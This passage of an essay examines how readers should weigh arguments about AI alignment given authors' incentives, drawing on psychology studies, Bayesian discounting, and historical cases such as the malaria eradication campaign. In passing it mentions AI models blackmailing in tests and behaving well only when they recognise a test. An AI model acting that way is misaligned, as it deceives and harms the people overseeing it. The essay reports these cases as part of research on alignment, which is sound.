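Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the reasoning about silent companies in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player tried to guess the number, and the first earned more if the guess was high. In theory, only a player with a 1 has any reason to stay silent, but players often hid other low numbers too, and guessers assumed that the hidden numbers were higher than they were. Guessers did better when they learned the right answer after each round, which is feedback that readers of arguments about superintelligence don't get.

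Telling people about a conflict of interest may not help either. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with suggestions from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than people who weren't told about the conflict.

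Doctors seem to discount industry research more readily. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed internists summaries of invented drug trials, randomly labelled as funded by industry, funded by government or with no funding stated. The doctors trusted the industry-funded trials less, even when the methods were rigorous. Oostrom notes, however, that studies of how prescriptions respond to trial results do not take into account who funded the trials. If regulators and doctors now make no allowance for funding, discounting sponsored results properly would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10% and prescriptions by 8–18%.

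Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke explain why people find this difficult in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994). To remove a bias from their judgement, people have to notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust accordingly. Someone who knows only that an author has a stake in the conclusion still has to guess the size of the bias. They may correct too little, as people did with the jar of coins, or too much, by dismissing a sound argument. The Treasury's percentages are useful because officials don't have to guess.

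### Choosing a value for alignment arguments

No comparable percentage exists for arguments that hard alignment work is unnecessary, because they can't yet be checked against outcomes the way the Treasury can check old estimates against final bills. Nobody has yet built a system far more capable than people and seen whether ordinary methods kept it aligned. Forecasts about narrower questions, such as whether the next model will pass a particular deception test, can be scored within months. The scores would show which forecasters lean towards good news, though someone could be accurate about the next model and still be wrong about much stronger ones.

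Until better evidence is available, the range of 0.12 to 0.38 from Oostrom's drug trials is a reasonable starting point for authors with a direct financial interest, whether they are a company's staff or critics whose income depends on the problem staying open. The true value could well be higher, because the trials limited the sponsor's influence through random allocation, concealed treatments and standard measures of success, and an essay about alignment has none of these safeguards. A lower value seems fair for someone like Garriga-Alonso, who had mixed motives and no product to sell.

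Even this rough range limits how far an argument taken on trust can move a reader, because the argument's likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/b. If b is 0.12, the ratio is at most about 8.3, and a reader who began 20% confident could reach at most 68%, however persuasive the argument. If b is 0.38, they could reach only 40%. Both are well short of the 90% confidence that the funder in the earlier example needed before dropping the work, so an interested author who wanted to persuade that funder would have to supply evidence the funder could check.

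## When suspicion of convenience misleads

The range of 0.12 to 0.38 for b covers authors with a stake in the conclusion on both sides of the alignment debate. A reader who applied it only to optimists would turn a fair correction into a way of ignoring them. Almost every conclusion benefits somebody, so anyone who wants to dismiss a view can find a person who gains from it.

An accusation of bias helps a reader choose between two sides only if it applies more strongly to one side than the other. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each publish an argument that would have a likelihood ratio of 4 if its author were unbiased. The arguments point in opposite directions, so a reader who starts at even odds stays there. If b is 0.3 for both authors, each ratio falls to about 1.95 and the arguments still cancel. But if b is 0.5 for the optimist and 0.1 for the pessimist, the ratios are 1.5 and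 about 2.9, and the reader should become 66% confident that the pessimist is right.

### Bulverism

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who as a small boy hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and just explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism, and insisted that people show that someone is wrong before explaining what led them to the mistake.

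The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel made a similar complaint in a 1934 logic textbook. Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, quotes their remark that people can "refute" any argument by inventing an unfavourable story about how its author came to believe it.

Taken literally, Lewis's rule would forbid most of the discounts calculated so far, since readers often can't show that an argument about superintelligence is wrong. But a careful reader can avoid Bulver's mistake, which is to assume that the conclusion is false and then explain the supposed error with a story about motives. Someone who says that Garriga-Alonso believes alignment is easy because he was tired of working on it makes this mistake. A reader can instead give his argument less weight because tired people may reason badly, which assumes nothing about alignment.

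### Four ways to call an opponent biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks what would give someone a good reason to think an opponent is biased, and examines four answers.

Bulver's method is one way that suspicion of convenience misleads. People who use it assume that they are right and their opponent is wrong, then reason that since the opponent is clever and well informed, the mistake must come from bias. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and rejects it because it would let people dismiss everyone who disagreed with them, including those who know far more than they do.

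A better reason to suspect bias is that the evidence allows only one sensible view. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen mentions members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen the photographs from space and still think the earth is flat. Bias, or something like it, best explains their belief. Ballantyne accepts this reasoning but thinks it rarely applies, because the evidence in most serious disagreements is much less clear. Nobody has evidence as clear as those photographs about how present alignment methods will work on far more capable systems.

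People can also point to something that tends to bias judgement. Ballantyne takes an example from David Christensen, in which you attend a contest for high-school musicians and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You now have a reason, independent of your own view of the performances, to discount his opinion.

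Ballantyne then adds that Aksel's father is a professional judge at these contests, and that his training helps him avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, one that counteracts a biasing factor. If the training also counteracts a father's bias towards his child, you no longer have good reason to think that this father is biased. So people need to look properly for anything that might cancel a bias before they call someone biased, because otherwise they could always justify the accusation by not looking.

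In the alignment debate, an author's convenient conclusion may deserve less suspicion if they habitually show drafts to hostile critics or have a record of accurate forecasts, including forecasts of bad news. Access to a company's unpublished test results gives an employee more evidence, but it doesn't stop them from reading that evidence too hopefully.

The remaining strategy is to establish first that one is unbiased oneself. If I know that I am unbiased, and one of us must be biased, I can conclude that you are. The philosopher Richard Fumerton openly reasons this way. He thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many other academics, and that this sometimes entitles him to discount their disagreement, though he admits that he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne objects that people are poor judges of their own bias.

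### The bias blind spot

The "bias blind spot" is the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested for it in 653 adults from Canada and the United States. Each participant read descriptions of seven biases, such as judging people by stereotypes, and rated how strongly they and the average participant showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). On average they gave themselves 4.20 and others 4.73. A second experiment, with 404 people and a different mix of biases, had participants rate themselves and others at separate points in the session. They still rated themselves as less biased, with averages of 4.36 for themselves and 4.84 for others.

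These gaps are modest, but participants cannot, on average, be less biased than the average participant, so some of them must have been wrong. People who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability tended to have slightly larger gaps (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). Mandel and colleagues found that people with large gaps were actually less prone to only one of the six biases measured.

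Mandel and colleagues suspect that the way psychologists ask the questions causes part of the effect. The descriptions told participants that people in general show these biases, which they could reasonably have taken as information about the average participant but not about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% rated others above the middle of the scale, and about 50% rated themselves above it. The gaps may therefore overstate how much people flatter themselves.

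Other research suggests that disagreement by itself makes people suspect bias. Ballantyne describes an experiment with American and Canadian students after the US president decided to invade Iraq. Students who disagreed with the decision saw more self-interest behind it than those who agreed, although both groups were judging the same president.

Ballantyne concludes that people have good reason to call their opponents biased in fewer cases than they think. People can still discount Aksel's father if he has no special training, or scientists whom the oil industry pays to dispute climate change. In harder cases they should doubt their own judgement about who is biased. They should also become less confident in their controversial views, because they can't dismiss as many of the people who disagree with them.

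This criticism applies less to a value of b taken from drug trials, because that value doesn't depend on a reader's impression of anyone's character. But readers still choose whom to apply it to, and small misjudgements add up. Suppose b is really 0.3 for every author in a debate, but a reader uses 0.5 for the side they dislike and 0.1 for the side they like. One pair of equally good opposing arguments would move this reader from 50% to 66% confidence in the side they like. Five independent pairs would move them to 97%.

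### Checking unwelcome arguments more strictly

Readers can also become biased without making any unfair criticisms. As Worsnip describes, motivated reasoners look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. Suppose a reader meets 40 flawed arguments that alignment is easy and 40 flawed arguments that it is hard, and each careful check catches half of the flaws that remain. A reader who hopes alignment is easy might check the arguments that it is easy once and the arguments that it is hard three times. They would reject 20 of the first group and 35 of the second. Every rejection would be correct, but they would still believe 20 bad arguments that alignment is easy and only 5 that it is hard.

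In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people's reasoning worse. Someone who has read about overconfidence and motivated reasoning has more ways to find fault with an argument. If they use this knowledge only on arguments they dislike, they may end up further from the truth than someone who never learned about biases.

An accusation of convenience is especially easy to misuse because people can make it without understanding the argument. A critic has to read a paper to show that its experiment on deception was flawed, but can see from the first page that its author works for an AI company. Someone who already believes that alignment is hard can reject any number of optimistic papers this way and feel that they are being careful each time.

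When readers find a flaw in one study, they should look for the same flaw in studies with the opposite result but, as Olga's case showed, they needn't run the same number of checks on every result.

### When welcome news counts as bad news

Some readers overcorrect by treating the convenience of a conclusion as a sign that it is false. If b is 0.5, an argument that alignment is easy has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a reader's probability from 20% to 27%. A reader who instead uses a ratio of 1/2 because the conclusion is welcome will lower their probability to 11%.

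The difference grows as evidence accumulates. Five independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5 should together take the reader from 20% to about 65%. At a ratio of 1/2 each, they would take the reader below 1%, and every report that alignment was going well would make the reader more confident that it is hard. A ratio below 1 makes sense only if there is some evidence that people argue harder when their conclusion is false, as when the owner of an empty box bids more for a clever arguer.

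It is also a mistake to give a conclusion extra credit for being unwelcome. When an author argues against their own interests, readers can reduce the discount, perhaps to nothing. Removing the discount entirely restores the argument's original ratio of 4 but can't raise it further, since people also reach unwelcome conclusions by reasoning badly.

### Telling bias from insider knowledge

An insider accused of bias can reply that they know more. Oliver, for example, could say that people who work in opera recommend it because they have seen what it does for audiences. Gregory Lewis, who described Oliver's case, suggests three ways to test such a reply.

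One way to tell whether insiders' optimism reflects knowledge or bias is to see how they do on related questions. If they know more than outsiders, they should be better at predicting, for example, how expert opinion will shift. AI company staff and outside critics could also both forecast how the next model will do on tests of deception. If the staff's forecasts were more accurate, and their errors were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic, they would probably have useful knowledge. If they kept expecting better results than the models achieved, bias would be the better explanation.

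Another test is which way capable people move when they change their minds. If the best thinkers among opera's supporters tend to switch to charities that prevent malaria, this counts against opera and against the idea that its supporters have special insight. In the alignment debate, well-known people have moved in both directions: Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple became more optimistic, whereas Yudkowsky started out expecting AI to be good and became alarmed. A few famous cases prove little, because journalists report the most striking changes. A proper test would count everyone who changed their mind and measure their ability independently of whether they now agree with the person doing the count.

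The third test is whether people's beliefs depend on which idea they met first. Lewis suggests comparing people who loved opera before they thought about human welfare with people who thought about welfare first. Suppose that 60% of researchers who joined an AI company before studying alignment think current methods are enough, compared with 30% of those who studied alignment first. If both groups now know the same arguments, the order should not matter, so the gap suggests that an early commitment has biased at least one of them. Either group could be biased, since people who studied alignment first may have become attached to the idea that it is hard. The groups may also have differed from the start, since people who already thought alignment was easy may have been more willing to join an AI company without studying it.

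### Whether it is wrong to question people's motives

Voicing a suspicion may be wrong even when the suspicion is well founded. Smyth describes a man who advises a friend to seem mild and unambitious if she wants to succeed at work. A third person tells him that he only says this because he fears she will get the jobs he wants. Smyth argues that remarks like this are usually a form of humiliation, and that people have a duty not to humiliate others without good reason.

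On Smyth's account, a speaker who attributes a hidden motive to someone must be reasonably sure of it and must have a worthwhile aim, such as helping the person to change or warning others. The remark must also be an effective way to achieve that aim, without doing more harm than good. People often fail the first condition because a story about someone's motives can feel obvious without evidence. Their remarks are also often ineffective, because someone who feels humiliated tends to become defensive. Smyth thinks people can sometimes meet all these conditions. If a judge gives black defendants 50% more jail time than others for the same crimes, the records are strong evidence of bias, and exposing it matters a great deal.

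Flowerree, in *When to Psychologize?*, sets a stricter standard. People should accept the reasons a sincere person gives for a belief unless they are in a position to know that something else is moving that person. In one example, you know from long experience that your partner is being stubborn about a restaurant because her blood sugar is low. In another, Brad's manager tells him his work is poor, and he decides she is just being "hormonal". Flowerree thinks Brad wrongs his manager but you don't wrong your partner. You have a good record of recognising low blood sugar, whereas men have a long history of wrongly dismissing women as Brad does.

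Flowerree thinks that Brad would wrong his manager even if he kept the thought to himself. On this view, it is also bad reasoning to conclude that someone has a fault because many people in the same group have it. This might seem to rule out discounting an argument because of its author's job. When b is 0.38, the author is more likely to be unbiased than committed, so we are far from knowing that the author is acting in bad faith.

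But a reader who discounts an argument still considers the author's reasons and gives them some weight, and doesn't conclude that this particular author is biased. Flowerree accepts that people can consider such an explanation without endorsing it, but warns that considering it may unfairly lower someone's credibility. That risk seems acceptable if readers apply the same discount to everyone with a similar stake, and if authors can reduce the discount by supplying evidence. Flowerree's emphasis on track records is also useful. Drug trials provide a track record for suspicions about financial interests, but there is nothing comparable for guesses about whether a researcher was tired or wanted attention.

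Worsnip (*In Defense of Psychologizing*, 2026) disagrees with both of them, arguing that questioning someone's motives is not necessarily uncivil or disrespectful and is often the only practical way to criticise a view. Shields (*Psychologizing, Authority, and Propaganda*, 2026) argues that people should question the motives of those in powerful official positions by default, but hesitate more with everyone else. Shields worries that the habit could otherwise lead people to treat ordinary citizens as unfit to take part in politics. On this view, it is fairer to question the motives of the head of a large AI company than those of a researcher with a blog.

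Smyth and Flowerree are right about a lot of online argument, but their objections are weaker when much depends on whether the public believes someone. A government about to rely on a company's safety claims needs to know the company's interests. Critics can usually report these without guessing at anyone's thoughts. If they say that an author owns shares in the company, readers can check this and decide how much to discount the argument. Critics need much more evidence to claim that the author believes the argument because of the shares.

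### Reversing the conclusion

Before discounting an argument, readers can ask whether they would have raised the same suspicion if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose an employee of an AI company reports that a model behaved honestly in an experiment, and a reader objects that the situation was artificial, that the employee tested only one model and that the employee has an interest in the result. If the same experiment had found deception, the situation would have been just as artificial, and the employee would still have tested only one model. A reader who would have overlooked those two faults in an alarming result should not hold them against the reassuring one.

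An employee who reported deception would be arguing against their employer's interests and would deserve less suspicion, so the objection about interest needs a different comparison. The reader should reverse the interest as well, and imagine that the report of deception came from someone whose grants depend on alignment being hard. A reader who would set b at 0.3 for the employee should use about the same figure for the grant holder, unless they can point to a relevant difference, such as a better record of forecasts.

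Imagination is not very reliable for this purpose. Ballantyne notes that trying to argue against their own first judgement can leave people more convinced that they were right. It is safer for the reader to compare two real papers, one from each side, or to have a colleague hide a paper's results and write down objections and a value for b before seeing them. If the results then add no information except which side the paper supports, the reader should keep that value.

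## Biases in favour of difficulty

Most people would like alignment to be easy, but some biases make problems look harder than they are. Readers may be too impressed by laborious work and harsh verdicts. Researchers may need the problem to be hard, or may have joined the field because they thought it was hard.

### When effort and complexity look like quality

In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge a poem. Those told that the poet had spent 18 hours on it rated it more highly, and thought a magazine would pay more for it, than those told 4 hours. In a second experiment, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. In a third, which used pictures of medieval armour, the hours the blacksmith had supposedly spent affected people's ratings more when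 the picture was blurry.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *“The Effort Heuristic” Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. According to the entry for *The effort heuristic* in an online atlas of replications, the painting result held up but the poem result did not, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. The effect may also depend on which belief people have in mind. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that people took effort as a sign of quality after thinking that good art takes effort, but not after thinking that it takes talent.

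The effect is real in some settings but unreliable. It seems most likely to matter for alignment when readers can't judge the work itself, as with the blurry armour. They may be more impressed by a research programme that took years than by a quick fix like the one Leike described, in which some extra training data almost eliminated blackmail in tests.

People may also expect a complicated problem to need a complicated explanation. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, tested this with invented stories, such as one about a university having a great year. They asked 286 participants how complex a satisfying explanation would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers averaged 4.95 for stories with one detail and 5.59 for stories with three. Length alone does not explain this, because in another study, with 253 people, every story had two details, and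 participants still expected more complex explanations when one detail was good news and the other bad (5.67 against 5.15).

Lim and Oppenheimer also had 523 people rate explanations that earlier participants had written. People found more complex explanations more satisfying, even for simple events. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones. But the psychologist Tania Lombrozo had found that people diagnosing imaginary alien diseases preferred one disease to two, unless the two-disease explanation was at least ten times as probable. Johnson, Valenti and Keil point out in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* that each preference can be reasonable, because simple explanations are generally more probable to begin with and complex ones often fit the evidence better.

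Most people probably see alignment as more like the university than the alien diseases, so they may find a complicated account of it more satisfying. But the differences Lim and Oppenheimer found were small. They also asked about explanations rather than solutions, and a problem with a complicated cause can have a simple fix.

Long lists of requirements can mislead readers too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen before an AI disaster. He multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI instead listed things that would all have to go right, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. They disagree about much more than how to frame the argument, but the framing can have a large effect. If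 six steps each have a 60% chance, all six will happen less than 5% of the time, so disaster will look unlikely if they are presented as steps to disaster and almost certain if they are presented as steps to safety. Readers who see one kind of list should try writing the other.

### Difficult prose and harsh verdicts

Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, compared ten management journals and found that the more prestigious ones were harder to read (a correlation of 0.7). Armstrong also asked 32 academics to rate passages from management journals, varying the readability but not the content. The academics rated the research in the harder passages as more competent. Armstrong called this only modest support for the idea that unintelligible writing brings prestige. Hartley, Trueman and Meadows later examined the same idea and concluded that the evidence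 was not strong, as Armstrong acknowledged in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals* (1999).

Daniel Oppenheimer, who later worked with Lim, found the opposite in three experiments. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), he reported that people judged authors less intelligent when the text was more complex. Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated* describes an experiment with 35 Stanford undergraduates. Oppenheimer simplified the summary of a sociology dissertation by replacing every word of nine or more letters with a shorter synonym, and readers thought the simpler version's author was smarter. Many writers seem to expect the reverse. Rauchway's *How 'not' To Get An A* quotes Oppenheimer's poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, most of whom admitted making their writing more complex to seem clever.

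Both results could be right. Armstrong's academics were judging research, where difficult prose may suggest advanced work, while Oppenheimer's students may just have noticed clumsy writing. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) reports on experiments by Lombrozo and a doctoral student, in which technical terms made explanations harder to understand but could also hide that they were circular. An alignment paper should therefore get no extra credit for technical language, whichever side it takes.

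Harsh verdicts seem to impress people more consistently. For *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile took two New York Times book reviews by the same critic and edited each into a positive and a negative version. According to The Dish (2014), which quotes the journalist Clive Thompson's interview with Amabile, the 55 students who read them thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot", though less warm and more cruel. Amabile's abstract, reproduced in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, adds that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent even when independent judges thought the positive review had better and more forceful content. People may criticise partly to seem intelligent. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes a companion study in which people gave more negative ratings when they thought their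 audience had higher status than they did.

A researcher who predicts that a safety plan will fail may therefore sound cleverer than one who predicts that it will work, even if their reasons are equally good. But an optimist who calls fears of AI catastrophe muddled and unscientific is also being harsh, and may sound cleverer for the same reason.

### Careers, identity and favourite methods

Garriga-Alonso warned that "people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger", but he also saw this incentive as a reason to trust some of the field's own results. Researchers at FAR.AI, where he once worked, found that larger models are not consistently better at resisting jailbreaks without safety training, but that they learn more efficiently from it, which might eventually give defenders the advantage. He thought readers could trust this fairly reassuring result partly because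 safety researchers are unlikely to be biased against finding problems.

This reasoning works if the researchers' only bias is towards finding problems. A researcher who would report a problem whatever the evidence never writes a reassuring report, so any reassuring report must come from an unbiased researcher and keeps its full likelihood ratio. But safety researchers can have other motives, such as wanting to reassure the public if they work for an AI company.

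Researchers' identities can depend on the problem too. An alignment researcher who previously studied how the brain produces cognitive biases suggests that people in the field may be attached to their theories, their group or an image of themselves as farsighted and able to face bad news. Others may just want a bright future. The same researcher roughly estimated how small biases multiply when people choose, weigh and remember evidence, and then learn from colleagues who do the same. By that estimate, a scientist who reads both sides but is less careful about the other steps might arrive at about 70% when the accurate figure is 50%. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the error could go in either direction.

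Social pressure may also discourage optimism. A writer who suggested on LessWrong that alignment might be relatively easy said that posting felt slightly stressful, because people there might consider it morally wrong or think the writer wasn't taking the problem seriously. The writer wasn't sure this impression was accurate, and several replies were warm. One commenter guessed that people who think AI companies are reckless may exaggerate the danger to compensate. If so, they are mistakenly raising a probability because the stakes are high.

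Even an imagined penalty can keep people quiet. If a forum has 50 optimists and 50 pessimists, and half of the optimists say nothing, two-thirds of the opinions readers see will be pessimistic.

Researchers can also become attached to intricate methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge. Many chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. When a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, they complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied researchers, which made it hard to give up.

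These cases are some evidence that specialists can resist simple answers for too long. But Sutton chose them when he already knew which methods had won, and did not count the simple methods that failed. The successful methods also needed computers to improve for decades. And chess researchers could see who won each game, whereas nobody has a comparable test of whether a training method would keep a far more capable system aligned.

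### Who joins the field and who leaves

Even if no individual researcher were biased, pessimists could be overrepresented in the field. Suppose 10,000 computer scientists read the case that alignment is hard, and 1,000 find it convincing. If 20% of those 1,000 join the field, and 0.5% of the others do, the field will have 200 people who think alignment is hard and 45 who don't. About 82% of specialists will then think it is hard, compared with 10% of everyone who read the case.

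Selection also happens when people leave the field. Garriga-Alonso, an optimist, has left. Some pessimists leave too, since people who think the research is hopeless may prefer to campaign for a halt, as MIRI now does. The researchers who remain will tend to think the problem is hard but solvable.

Specialists may also think alignment is hard because they understand it better. Comparing specialists with outsiders can show that the two groups disagree, but usually not why. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. The specialists may have known more, or people who were already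 worried may have been more likely to specialise.

Some of the forecasts can now be checked, which helps a little. On average, the specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both estimates were far too low, though the specialists' was closer. The specialists may have known something useful about the speed of AI progress, but someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about how hard it will be to control the resulting systems.

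Expertise also helps more with some questions than others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposing views of expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that it is reliable when the subject has stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but picking stocks does not. Alignment researchers get quick feedback only on present models, so their judgement deserves more deference on those models than on far more capable systems.

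Knowledge does not necessarily protect people from bias. In a 2006 study of political arguments, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that the people with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly thinking of objections. An alignment specialist may likewise be very good at finding flaws in an optimistic argument, including flaws that don't matter much.

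Following the same people over time would better separate selection from knowledge. A training programme for alignment researchers could ask all its applicants how hard they think the problem is, then ask both those it accepted and those it rejected again a year later. If the people it trained became more pessimistic than similar applicants it rejected, selection at entry would not explain the change. They might have learned something or absorbed their mentors' opinions. To tell which, the programme could also test whether they had become better at predicting the results of alignment experiments.

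### Why opposite biases do not cancel

Biases on each side don't cancel out, even when they are equally strong, so taking all the arguments at face value gives the wrong answer. Suppose an unbiased person would find a particular optimistic argument 90% of the time if alignment were easy and 10% of the time if it were hard, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose also that a pessimistic argument has a ratio of 4 in the other direction. Taken at face value, the two arguments move a reader from even odds to 69% confidence that alignment is easy.

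If b is 0.3 for both authors, the ratios fall to about 2.5 and 1.95. The reader should then be only 56% confident that alignment is easy. The same bias reduces the stronger argument's ratio more, so the reader has to discount each argument before combining them.

Far more money also depends on people believing that alignment is easy than on their believing it is hard. Large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres, and alignment research costs a tiny fraction of that. But this doesn't mean that b is far higher for every company employee than for every alignment researcher. A researcher whose salary depends on one grant may care about the grant as much as an executive cares about a fortune in shares.

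The extra money may matter more because it pays for more attempts. Suppose ten people try to show that alignment is easy and two try to show that it is hard, and the public sees one successful argument from each side. Suppose also that each argument would have a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. Even if all twelve people are unbiased, the optimistic argument's ratio falls to 1.12, while the pessimistic argument's falls only to 2.67. A reader who started at even odds should now be about 70% confident that alignment is hard. If pessimists had made more of the attempts, perhaps because optimists rarely write about alignment, the adjustment would favour the optimists.

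Biases in the reader need a different correction, because b measures only the author's commitment to a conclusion. A reader who may be too impressed by effort, jargon or harshness can restate each argument in a few plain sentences before judging its strength, leaving out how long the work took and how scornful the author was. Two people can do this for each other's favourite arguments.

Selection affects how much a reader should infer from the number of specialists who agree. In the example of the 10,000 computer scientists, a reader who heard only that 82% of specialists think alignment is hard would greatly overestimate how convincing the case had been. But selection does not weaken a specialist's argument if the reader can check it. If a specialist shows that a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the result is just as informative whether or not they were a pessimist when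 they joined the field.

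## Easy solutions in other fields: three that failed and three that worked

In other fields, we now know how some proposed easy solutions to hard problems turned out. Spraying houses with DDT did not eradicate malaria, a group of summer students failed to build a working visual system, and an encryption scheme that experts had studied for eleven years was broken in about an hour. But antibiotics cure most stomach ulcers, a drink of sugar and salt saves most people with cholera, and three short formulas settled an 87-year-old question in algebra. Any difference between the failures and the successes that was visible before the results came in might help readers judge arguments that alignment is easy.

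### Spraying against malaria

In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign to eradicate malaria from much of the world. Mosquitoes spread the disease, and many rest on the inside walls of houses, where the new insecticide DDT kept killing them for months. According to *Global Fight against Malaria*, two sprayings a year were enough, which made DDT cheaper and simpler to use than earlier products. Field trials had shown that spraying could stop transmission and that malaria did not necessarily return afterwards.

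*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the programme's planners assumed that they already had all the knowledge they needed, that further research was unnecessary and that no country should depart from the central plan. A UNICEF official told the agency's board that experts now knew the exact schedule, which was four or five years of campaigning followed by three of consolidation. WHO preferred to train young newcomers because experienced malaria scientists might insist on adapting the plan to local conditions.

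Almost everyone would have gained if the claim had been true, and some people gained as soon as others accepted it. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods. In the United States, which provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, a strong lobby sought money for eradication. Paul Russell, a malaria specialist with the Rockefeller Foundation, argued that the disease could leave a community open to "political germs", by which he presumably meant communism.

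The planners had good reasons for doubt before they began. Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had appeared in Greece in 1951. Supporters of the campaign knew this and took it as a reason to hurry and finish before DDT stopped working. Critics at the 1955 assembly that approved the plan objected that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. The campaign left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, although *Malaria eradication in Mexico* says the excluded territories had 90% of the world's cases and deaths.

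At first, India's cases fell from 75 million to a few thousand within a few years, and *The Global Health System* credits the programme with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them fairly rich or islands. But in southern Mexico mosquitoes began to avoid the sprayed surfaces, and elsewhere the malaria parasite became resistant to chloroquine, a standard drug. Baird (2019), in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history*, blames the programme for relying too heavily on DDT and chloroquine when it had few alternatives to either. Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria specialists, but its monitoring system did not react to four years of worsening figures, and a large epidemic followed in 1968. In 1969, 14 years into the programme, WHO's member states accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future.

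The campaign had also weakened the research that might have rescued it. Nájera and colleagues recount that support for malaria research shrank quickly, and that there seemed little point in training scientists to study a disease expected to disappear soon. The decline lasted about ten years, until the US army, facing drug-resistant malaria in Vietnam, began a large research programme. A funder who stops alignment research too soon would likewise lose the benefit of the work in the meantime and then have to rebuild the field. The earlier calculation of when to stop left this out, so a funder should want somewhat more than 90% confidence before stopping.

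### A summer to build a visual system

In July 1966 the mathematician Seymour Papert wrote a memo called *The Summer Vision Project* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It proposed that the AI group's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". They would start with a program that separated simple objects, such as balls and bricks, from their background. By the end of August they hoped to handle more complicated objects, and the final goal was a program that could name the objects in a scene. People retelling the story often say that Papert or his colleague Marvin Minsky expected students to solve all of computer vision in a summer, but the memo's goals were more modest.

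The plan suited the group, which had students to occupy. Papert wrote that he had chosen the task partly because people could work on pieces of it independently. There was also some evidence that the plan might work. In 1963 Lawrence Roberts, also at MIT, had written a thesis on a program that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of blocks from photographs. Seeing also feels easy, because people don't notice how much work their brains are doing.

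No such system existed by the end of the summer, and it took nearly another half century to build programs that could reliably name ordinary objects in ordinary photographs. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate in a contest with 1,000 object categories from about 26% to about 15%, and by 2015 the best systems matched a trained person. The method that worked was the general kind Sutton favours, but it needed more than a million labelled photographs and computers far more powerful than those of 1966.

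The plan was much too optimistic, but it did little harm. The students could test the idea directly, and the mistake took up one summer. Nobody stopped other vision research in the expectation of a solution.

### A scheme that survived eleven years of attack

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a contest to find replacements. One entry, SIKE, used a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011.

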